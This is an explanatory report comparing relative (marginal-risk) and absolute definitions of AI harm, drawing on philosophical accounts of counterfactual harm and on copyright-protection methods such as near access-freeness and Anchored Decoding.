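# Defining AI harm by comparison with a reference model instead of an absolute limit

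## What is the difference between a relative and an absolute definition of harm?

Under a relative definition of harm, an AI model is dangerous only to the extent that it makes things worse than some reference would, such as a search engine, a human expert or an older model. Under an absolute definition, the danger is the total harm the model may cause, regardless of what the alternatives can do. A model with the same test results can therefore be acceptable under one definition and unacceptable under the other. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have to choose between these definitions whenever they decide whether to release a new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current ability) and with what safeguards.

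The harms at issue are mostly severe, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or an attack on a power grid. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk over time, combines these into the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour, which weights the size of each possible harm by its probability. This number, written here as R(model), applies to a model in a particular setting, since it can change with the computing power available to the model or the conditions of its deployment.

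### The two tests

Under an absolute standard, a model passes if

R(model) ≤ L

where L is a limit that does not depend on what other models or tools can do. Older industries have many such limits. In US aviation, as Koessler and colleagues report, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A competitor's worse record has no bearing on whether an aircraft or a reactor meets these figures.

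Under a relative standard, a model passes if

R(model) − R(reference) ≤ m

or, in the form of a ratio, if

R(model) / R(reference) ≤ k

where m and k are the margins allowed. The usual name for the difference is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the term an early and influential use in AI. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, and they defined marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Relative standards also exist outside AI. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point to a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good",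 under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In the notation above, m = 0.

The word "absolute" can mislead because it can also describe an increase measured as a difference instead of a ratio. Koessler and colleagues use it this way when they recommend that, where AI worsens an existing risk, a limit should usually apply to the marginal risk, with the increase measured in absolute terms. Their reason is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit on that difference is still a relative standard in this report's sense, since it needs a reference.

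A relative definition can limit either the ratio or the difference between two models' risks, and these limits can lead to different decisions. If a model raises the chance of some disaster from 0.1% to 0.4%, the ratio is 4 and the difference is 0.3 percentage points. A developer who allows a doubling would block the model, while one who allows a 5-point rise would release it. The sensible decision depends on how bad the disaster is.

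For some risks, the comparison adds nothing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of an attack without large language models and then how much the models add, but notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. If R(reference) is zero, the difference equals R(model), the ratio is undefined, and a limit on marginal risk is the same as an absolute limit.

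### What a model can be compared with

The most traditional reference is a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds it from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which experts then review. A similar reference is the set of tools available in a stated past year, often 2023, which includes web search and may include early chatbots. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls both "pre-AI" baselines, meaning references without modern AI systems. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Researchers who test a model against either kind of baseline often report uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the reference tools.

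The reference can also be a human or a process that humans now run. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case of an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system but has no record of right answers to score either against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through such a case, comparing AI–human pairs with pairs of humans as evaluators of 200 synthetic bids for contracts. The AI–human pairs gave inconsistent decisions slightly less often, a difference of −0.2%. This shows that a marginal risk can be negative, although the result measures only consistency, and two evaluators can agree on a bad bid.

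Developers also use other models as the reference. This may be the developer's own previous model, which it knows well and can run at will, or a competitor's, which it usually knows much less about. Williams and colleagues list both, and regard the comparison with competitors as unusual compared with how other industries use marginal risk.

The reference can be a model trained without certain data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one that had no access to a given copyrighted work. The paper's guarantee, called near access-freeness, limits how much more likely any output can be under the real model than under the safe one.

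### An invented example

A hypothetical developer gives novices a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, and records how many complete it. With its new model, 30% do. The developer's rule allows this rate to be at most 5 percentage points higher than with the reference model.

| Reference | Success with the reference | Difference | Ratio | Verdict at a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
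| No AI | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 | Fails |
| Tools of 2023 | 12% | 18 points | 2.5 | Fails |
| Developer's last model | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 | Passes, just |
| Rival's model | 28% | 2 points | 1.07 | Passes |

An absolute limit of 20% would also block the new model. It would have blocked the developer's last model and the rival's too, which are the two references the new model passes against. A good result in a comparison is therefore weak evidence about total risk unless the reference is itself acceptable.

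Moving the reference to the other side of the inequality makes the relation between the two standards plainer:

R(model) ≤ R(reference) + m

Each row of the table then implies a ceiling on the success rate. The ceiling is 15% with no AI as the reference, 17% with the tools of 2023, 30% with the developer's last model and 33% with the rival's. As long as the reference doesn't change, a relative standard works like an absolute one whose limit depends on the choice of reference. Here that choice can move the ceiling by up to 18 points, more than three times the margin.

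The percentages are success rates, which are only one factor in risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because outcomes also depend on human behaviour and deployment conditions.

### A different world and a different model

A reference can be a counterfactual world in which the developer does not release the model. Koessler and colleagues adapt the legal "but-for" test to AI to determine whether the harm would have occurred without the model. Applying this test requires predicting what people would do instead. A would-be attacker might turn to another model, hire a chemist or give up.

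A reference can also be a model used only for comparison. An evaluator puts the same questions to both models and compares the outputs, without predicting anything about the world. The safe model of Vyas and colleagues is of this type. Nobody has to deploy it or assume that it would be on the market if the real model were not. The "safe reference model" in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, is a real model whose risks count as acceptable, but it too is used only for comparison.

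A rival's model can serve as a point of comparison or as an estimate of what would happen without the new model, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In the invented example, the new model scores 2 points above the rival's. Releasing it would raise novices' success by the same 2 points only if everyone who would use the new model would otherwise have used the rival's. Williams and colleagues doubt this for real attackers, who may not know that a more permissive model exists or may find it hard to switch. Suppose that only half of the novices would have used the rival's model, and that the rest would have gone without AI. Their success rate without the new model would have been the average of 28% and 10%, or 19%. Release then adds 11 points, and the model fails.

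### Why developers prefer to compare

The main reason is that total risk is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and have left little evidence. In nuclear engineering, analysts can often start from historical rates of component failure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative, with numbers that often come from experts. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, still describes evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

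How far a comparison helps can be seen in a very simple model of misuse. Let the expected harm in a year be

N × q × H

where N is the number of attempts, q the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. For biological attacks, nobody knows N or H with any precision, while an experiment can give at least a rough value for q. In the ratio of the risks with two different models, N and H cancel as long as they are the same for both, and only the two success rates remain: 30/25, or 1.2. In the difference they do not cancel. It comes to N × H × 0.05, so a margin of 5 points does not correspond to any particular amount of harm until someone supplies the missing numbers. The form that is easiest to estimate is thus the ratio, which is the one Koessler and colleagues advise against. And N may not stay the same, since a model that is more popular or easier to use could attract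 more attempts.

A relative definition also suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer controls only the risk that the model adds. Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

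### Who picks the reference, and does it move?

The verdict depends heavily on the reference, which developers currently largely choose for themselves. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge a system by criteria set in advance and against a stable baseline. AI developers variously compare their models with humans, past years, their own earlier models and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they mean. A reader told of a "small marginal risk" may therefore not know whether the comparison is with a search engine or with last month's best model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing open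 models against existing tools and proprietary models, and reports that most current evaluations still do not do this systematically.

Even an honest and explicit choice of baseline leaves details open. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a baseline that includes current AI should count the company's own systems or only its competitors' systems, and whether it should count systems that competitors haven't released yet. They warn that if unreleased systems count, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

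The other worry is that the reference changes with each release. Once the developer in the invented example releases its new model, it becomes the "last model" for the next comparison, and the ceiling on novices' success rises from 30% to 35% even though the margin is still 5 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls relying on this kind of comparison for successive open-weight releases a "slippery slope", since a company cannot effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public. A reference fixed at 2023 avoids this problem but has another drawback. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, threats change over the years, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a standard tied to 2023 does not reflect those changes.

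## When does being worse off than in some alternative count as harm?

Marginal risk applies to AI models an idea that philosophers have long used to define harm to a person. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. An event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. That closest world is therefore the reference for judging harm.

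Joel Feinberg defended an influential version of this account in 1986, and Rabenberg, in *Harm*, also lists Justin Klocksiem and Derek Parfit as defenders. The account covers earthquakes and illnesses as well as actions, and harm can occur without anyone having done wrong. The account concerns harm on balance. A life-saving operation benefits the patient overall, but its invasiveness harms the patient in one respect, which philosophers call "pro tanto" harm. Hanna argues that pro tanto harm still matters, since it gives doctors a reason to develop less invasive treatments.

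### Gifts that never arrive

The philosopher Ben Bradley objects with a story in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harms Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin.

Klocksiem replies that whether there is harm depends on which world is closest. In his version, Archie buys Jughead a hat and then decides to keep it. If Archie is selfish, he was always unlikely to hand the hat over. Jughead probably ends up without it even in the closest world where Archie doesn't make this decision, so the decision doesn't make Jughead worse off. Hanna accepts this for a selfish Archie, but not for one who sincerely meant to give the hat away until a fashion critic mocked it.

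Hanna argues that changing one's mind about a gift can be slightly harmful. The Joker seems to harm Robin by depriving him of the clubs, but he does so only by getting Batman to change his mind. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so either both of them harm Robin or neither does. Someone who thinks that neither does could require a minimum loss for something to count as harm, but that would exclude only small gifts. If Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, changing his mind would be a large harm. Hanna accepts this too, and denies that a large harm is always a strong reason against an act.

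The drawback of this reply is that it makes harm less important in ethics than most people suppose. Neil Feit has defended a smaller role for harm at length, and *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his defence fails. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether Robin had any claim to the clubs, and comparing his well-being in two worlds can't settle that.

### When something else would have done the damage

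In another of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Since he would have died anyway, the account implies that the heart attack was not harmful overall. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. In overdetermination, both causes act at once, as when two people shoot a victim simultaneously and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot leaves him worse off than he would have been without it, so the account implies that neither shooter harms him. The same reasoning underlies the claim that a risky AI model is harmless because a rival's model would have done the same damage.

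Klocksiem and Hanna reply that the heart attack is harmful in one respect but not overall. It hurts, and it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of the rest of his life. But it is worse for him on balance only if it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Bradley grants that this is somewhat plausible, since if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he would have little reason to care which cause came first.

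Parfit, and later Feit, answered that the two shooters harm the victim together. On this view, a group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, tests this on an imaginary journal that rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers turns it down. In his example, both reviewers turn down his paper, and each would have done so whatever the other did. The closest world in which they don't both reject it is one in which one of them still does, so the journal still turns it down. The pair of rejections therefore makes no more difference than either one alone. Parfit and Feit get their result by imagining a more distant world in which neither reviewer rejects the paper.

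Petersson prefers to keep the rule that harm must make a difference, and to find other reasons to hold people responsible. This position is consistent, but it means that two people can shoot a third dead without either of them, or the two together, doing harm.

In a case from Alastair Norcross that is harder to explain away, Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Without the restraint he learned in anger management, Knight would have dismembered Phil. The account implies that the choking benefits Phil. Bradley points out that people could then make their violence beneficial by becoming the kind of person who would otherwise do something worse.

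Hanna responds by changing the reference for free actions to the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type. The agent's most basic intention determines the type. Knight meant to hurt Phil, so the reference is a world in which he doesn't try to hurt Phil at all. If Knight couldn't control himself, Hanna keeps the original verdict. A developer that compares a new model with its own last one resembles Knight in that its own conduct supplies the reference.

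Philosophers continue to propose repairs to the comparative account. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* gives priority to the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises. Immerman defends another version in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, but Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this version fails when someone performs several actions at once.

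### People who would not otherwise exist

Some acts affect who will exist. In Parfit's main example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells, a community decides to use up its natural resources. For two centuries people are slightly better off, and after that the quality of life is much lower. But the decision also changes when people have children and with whom, so the people living then would very probably never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the decision has not made any of them worse off.

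Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating*, points out that if an act can harm people only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, then harm to the future victims of a radioactive waste policy is no reason against it. Most courts have reasoned similarly about children with serious genetic disorders whose parents received negligent medical advice, because with better advice the parents would have had a different child.

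David Boonin accepts the conclusion and holds that such choices are not wrong as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He thinks they seem wrong because a low quality of life usually means that something has made the person worse off. But philosophers who clearly distinguish the two still tend to think that the community acts wrongly.

Another reply is to compare whoever fits a description, such as "the couple's child", even if that is a different child in each world. Parfit doubted that this explains the wrong, because no familiar moral principle implies from such a comparison that the actual child was wronged. The difficulty is smaller for marginal risk, because R(model) − R(reference) is a difference between two totals, which don't have to include the same people. A regulator can object to a policy that raises the expected number of deaths without identifying anyone it made worse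 off.

### Past states and fixed levels

On a temporal account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this view in 1990 and later rejected it. The account gives simple answers in both Batman stories. The heart attack harms Batman, who was alive a moment earlier, and Robin is not harmed because he has lost nothing. But the account also implies that a thief who steals a drug that would have cured a patient's chronic illness does no harm, since the patient is no sicker than before. It also doesn't help with people who would not otherwise exist, since they have no earlier state. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a variant that combines a historical baseline with a separate theory of causation.

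Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman define harm without a comparison. In Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits the recipient on the head. The blow is a harm even if the gold more than makes up for it. For Shiffrin, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Harman lists bad states, including pain, disease, disability and death, and holds that causing someone to be in one of them is enough to harm them. An act can then harm people who would not exist without it.

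Rivera-Lopez has proposed a threshold account for cases of this kind, on which creating a child harms that child if the child's quality of life falls below some normal level. This is the closest counterpart in philosophy to an absolute standard, since the level doesn't depend on what the alternatives were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to decide what is normal, or what belongs on a list like Harman's. A non-comparative account may also not clearly distinguish a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save a life from someone who does it for no reason.

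A fixed threshold also misses losses that leave a person above it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot arguably harms the winner, who is still rich. An absolute limit on AI risk similarly misses increases in risk that stay below the limit. If the limit on novices' success rate at a dangerous task is 20%, a model that raises the rate from 5% to 19% passes.

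### Comparing with a default action

The comparative account assumes there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are a matter of chance, the standard theory of counterfactuals leaves it wildly indeterminate how good or bad any event is for a person. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, neither "the victim would have been better off otherwise" nor "the victim would not have been better off otherwise" is true.

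Richens and colleagues work with probabilities. They want AI systems that make decisions for people to be able to calculate harm, and they compare each action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is how well things go for the person, the harm of an action is the expected value of

max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

taken over what would have happened under the default, given what did happen. Cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero here and go into a separate sum for benefit.

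The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer treatment 1 even though the survival rates are the same.

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that patients have three independent hidden traits. Half are robust enough to recover by themselves, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in resistant patients who are not robust. They would have died without it, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, including the robust ones who would have survived without it. Patients who are both robust and allergic make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients, so the harm of treatment 2 is 0.1.

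Richens and colleagues also prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Both treatments raise the chance of survival by 0.3, but treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Marginal risk is also a difference between totals, so it can be zero even when a system harms some people and protects an equal number of others.

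The result depends on the default. The first column of figures below uses no treatment as the default, as Richens and colleagues do. The other columns use different defaults and follow from the same hidden traits.

| Doctor's choice | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 | Harm if the default is treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
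| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 is harmless compared with no treatment but harmful compared with treatment 2, which would have saved most of the patients who die under treatment 1. Richens and colleagues think the context usually suggests a default action to compare against. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, that is the natural default, and a doctor who gives nothing does harm. A passing stranger has no duty of care, so the natural default is to do nothing, and a stranger who does nothing causes no harm.

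The figure of 0.1 also depends on allergy and robustness being independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be zero. The survival rates would be the same in each case. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. The model also assumes that the hidden traits determine what would have happened to each patient, which is the kind of fact Wingårdh doubts.

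So an AI system cannot learn to avoid harm from data on outcomes alone. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on context, action and outcome will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. They propose subtracting a penalty for harm from the utility. In their model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

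Cases of preemption need an extra step. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If the default is that Alice doesn't steal, the total harm is zero, as on the simple account. Richens and colleagues therefore also define harm along chosen causal paths. They keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was (she stole nothing) and work out what would happen if Alice didn't steal either. Bob would keep his clubs, so Alice directly harms him.

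Which causal paths to count is a matter of judgement. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but the theft seems harmful and the shooting arguably doesn't. Richens and colleagues count the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting.

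### Adding a default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote Bradley's complaint that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and argue that a precise theory of causation clears up much of the jumble. Under their definition, an action harms a person if the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

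Their test for causation is the ordinary but-for test, except that it allows other facts to be held as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead when it hit him. If that fact is held fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him because being dead is worse than the default of being alive.

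Whether failing to benefit someone counts as harm depends mostly on the default. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Robin has no claim to golf clubs from Batman, but he might if he had been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season.

Whether harm is strict also depends on which actions the model includes. In another example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. If the only options were to steer into the fence or do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if the car had alerted him.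 If the model includes alerting Bob as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

The two groups each give counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor has done no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that giving no treatment would be a better one here. With that default, the doctor did harm under their definition, but only because the default was chosen to produce that result.

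Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so he dies either way. But the first sniper doesn't actually shoot, and if that is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The definition can also miss harms. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve then gives him the same amount, Bob ends up no worse off than in the obvious default, so the definition treats the theft as harmless.

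Neither group offers a general rule for choosing the default, and Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. Norcross, however, thinks that conversational context determines the relevant alternative, and concludes that harm can't play a fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him.

Beckers and colleagues describe how such a disagreement could arise in a hospital. An AI system classifies brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but it misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The family uses that outcome as the default. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, and that the patient's death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

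## What can be proved about a model that stays close to a safe one?

Copyright law already suggests a natural reference for comparison, an author who never had access to the work. In the United States, anyone suing for infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore don't infringe each other's copyright.

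Vyas and colleagues apply this idea to generative models of text, images or code. Users can't easily tell whether an output copies something in the training data. Near access-freeness (NAF) limits how far a model may depart from one that never saw a given work. It concerns only what the model produces, not whether a company may train on copyrighted works.

### The definition and the bound

The definition starts with a function called "safe". For each copyrighted work C, such as a photograph or a short story, this function returns a model trained without access to C. Given a prompt x, the real model produces an output y with probability p(y|x), and the safe model produces it with probability safe(y|x). The definition compares them through the quantity

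log₂ [ p(y|x) / safe(y|x) ]

which has the bit as its unit. At 1 bit, the real model is twice as likely as the safe one to produce the output. At 10 bits, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.

The two main ways to summarize this over all outputs are max-KL divergence and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Max-KL divergence is the largest value for any output the real model can produce. KL divergence is the average, weighted by how often the real model produces each output. A model is k-NAF if its divergence from the safe model is at most k for every prompt and every copyrighted work.

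With max-KL, the bound on copying has a very short proof. If the largest value is at most k, then for every output

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y|x)

Some outputs are similar enough to C to count as copies. Adding up both sides over all of these gives

p(copy) ≤ 2^k × safe(copy)

Suppose k is 10 and the safe model copies C with probability 2^-100. The real model then copies C with probability at most 2^10 × 2^-100 = 2^-90, which is less than one in 10^27. But if the safe model copied C one time in 10,000, the same k would allow the real model to copy it about 10% of the time. NAF limits the ratio of the two probabilities, so it gives a useful absolute limit only when the safe model almost never copies.

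Vyas and colleagues expect safe(copy) to be tiny in most cases, because the chance of reproducing a text by accident shrinks exponentially with its length. But if a prompt contains the work and tells the model to print it, the safe model will copy it, so the bound allows the real model to copy it too. They consider this correct, since people don't blame a word processor when a user pastes copyrighted text into it.

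A KL limit can allow much more copying than a max-KL limit of the same size. For example, a model might copy C one time in ten and otherwise behave like the safe model, which copies C with probability 2^-100. The log-ratio is about 97 bits when this model copies and slightly below zero otherwise, so the average is only about 9.5 bits. A KL limit of 10 bits would allow this model, but a max-KL limit of 10 bits would cap its copying rate at 2^-90.

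For KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues therefore prove a weaker bound:

p(copy) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × safe(copy) + δ

Here δ is the probability that the log-ratio differs from its average by more than a fraction ε. In the example above, the log-ratio is never near its average, so δ is 1 for any small ε and the bound is useless.

### Where the safe model comes from

The most direct way to get a safe model is "leave-one-out", which means removing every item that contains C from the training data and training again. This requires a separate training run for each copyrighted work, so it is infeasible for a dataset with millions of them.

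A method that takes less computation is to split the data into two halves, called shards, and train one model on each. If every copyrighted work appears in only one item, at least one of the two models was trained without it, and that model serves as the safe one for that work. Two training runs are therefore enough for all the works. If a work can appear in up to m items, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one of them must lack it. A model trained only on data from before the work existed would also qualify as safe for that work.

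All of this requires knowing which items contain a given work, and excerpts, quotations and fan fiction make that hard. A supposedly safe model trained on long extracts from a novel will copy it more often, which raises the bound. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) also conclude that NAF is unreliable because companies can choose the safe model. A company that has to defend itself could pick a different one for each prompt and each work, and a company with more resources could train better safe models and report a smaller k.

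### Combining two models that copy

The shards also provide a way to build a model that satisfies the definition. The CP-Δ algorithm ("copy protection" for a divergence Δ) takes the two shard models, q₁ and q₂, and gives each output the lower of its two probabilities. It then divides by Z, the sum of these lower values, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z

Suppose work A is in one shard and work B is in the other. Each shard's model reproduces the work in its shard half the time, and the two models agree on everything else.

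| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | After dividing by Z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never copies either work, even though each component copies half the time. Each of its outputs is twice as likely as under either component, so k is 1 bit.

The method works because only one of the models has memorised each work, while both have learned what is common to the whole dataset. Consensus sampling, a later method for harms other than copying, also relies on agreement between models. p(y|x) can't exceed q₁(y|x)/Z or q₂(y|x)/Z, so k is at most log₂(1/Z) for prompt x. If the two models have no outputs in common, Z is zero, and no model can stay within a finite k of both. For KL divergence, CP-Δ uses the geometric mean √(q₁q₂) instead of the minimum.

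Vyas and colleagues also prove that the combined model is no further from either shard model than the shard models are from each other, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). So its quality should be about that of a model trained on half the data. A developer would normally want the quality that comes from training on all of it.

Their other algorithm, CP-k, can start from the full model. It draws an output from that model and compares the output's probability under that model with its probability under each safe model. If any log-ratio is above a chosen threshold k, the algorithm discards the output and draws again. If a share ν of outputs passes, the resulting model is NAF with a bound of k + log₂(1/ν) bits. A threshold that rejects half of all outputs therefore gives a bound of k + 1 bits.

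Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, since it also lowers ν. In tests of next-word prediction, Chen and colleagues found that with a threshold of 1, most of the bounds were still above 1. Repeated sampling is also slow for image models, and *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative that needs only one pass.

### Tests on images and text

For their image experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two extra images to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, so that the copies made up about 2% of the training data. The model trained on all the data reproduced both images, while the model trained on each shard reproduced only the one it had seen. They then applied CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits, which rejected 3.5% of the outputs. None of the 2,000 images they sampled from the protected model was a copy.

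A bound of about 501 bits allows the protected model to be 2^501 times more likely to copy an image than the safe one. But an image has thousands of numbers in it, and Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a particular CIFAR-10 image with a probability of around 2^-7680. Even with the factor of 2^501, the protected model's probability of producing that image would be below 2^-7000. This estimate applies only to exact copies, and a slightly altered copy can infringe too. The evidence that the method also blocks near copies comes from the sample of 2,000 images rather than from the bound.

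The text experiment trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a web dataset and combined them with CP-Δ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than their components. For models with 350 million parameters, the max-KL allowance averaged 0.228 per token, or 7% of the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. For models with 125 million parameters, it averaged 13% of the entropy.

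These allowances add up over a text. Chen and colleagues estimated the bound for whole passages from GPT-2, an early language model that they had fine-tuned on medical abstracts, and found that it grew roughly in proportion to length. But the chance that a safe model reproduces a passage falls with length, so the limit on copying still shrinks for longer passages as long as the allowance per token is smaller than the entropy per token. Vyas and colleagues call this a crude interpretation, because it treats every token as average, which does not hold for a memorised passage.

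Chen and colleagues also tested memorisation directly. They repeated 600 training samples 40 times each and prompted the models with the first ten tokens of each. With CP-Δ, the continuations differed more from the originals.

### Anchored Decoding

Few developers will train a large model twice on separate halves of their data. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing an existing "risky" model with a much smaller safe one, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method needs no retraining but requires access to the risky model's next-token probabilities.

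It works by giving the output a budget of KL divergence from the safe model. At each token, the method looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within the available budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

p(next token) ∝ p_safe^w × p_risky^(1−w)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the risky model is already within the budget, w is 0 and the result is the risky model's own prediction. If no budget is left, w is 1 and the result is the safe model's prediction.

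Unused budget carries over. With an allowance of 1 per token, a first token that uses 0.2 leaves 1.8 for the second. The method also reduces the budget for suspicious prompts before it writes anything. It finds the five tokens in the prompt that the risky model predicted most strongly compared with the safe one, and deducts the average of their log-ratios. The opening line of a famous novel will usually lead to a larger deduction than an ordinary request, so the safe model writes the first few words. He et al. added this deduction because they found that copying tends to begin early in a continuation.

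The proof that the whole text stays within budget uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token. If that sum never exceeds K, the divergence over whole texts doesn't either.

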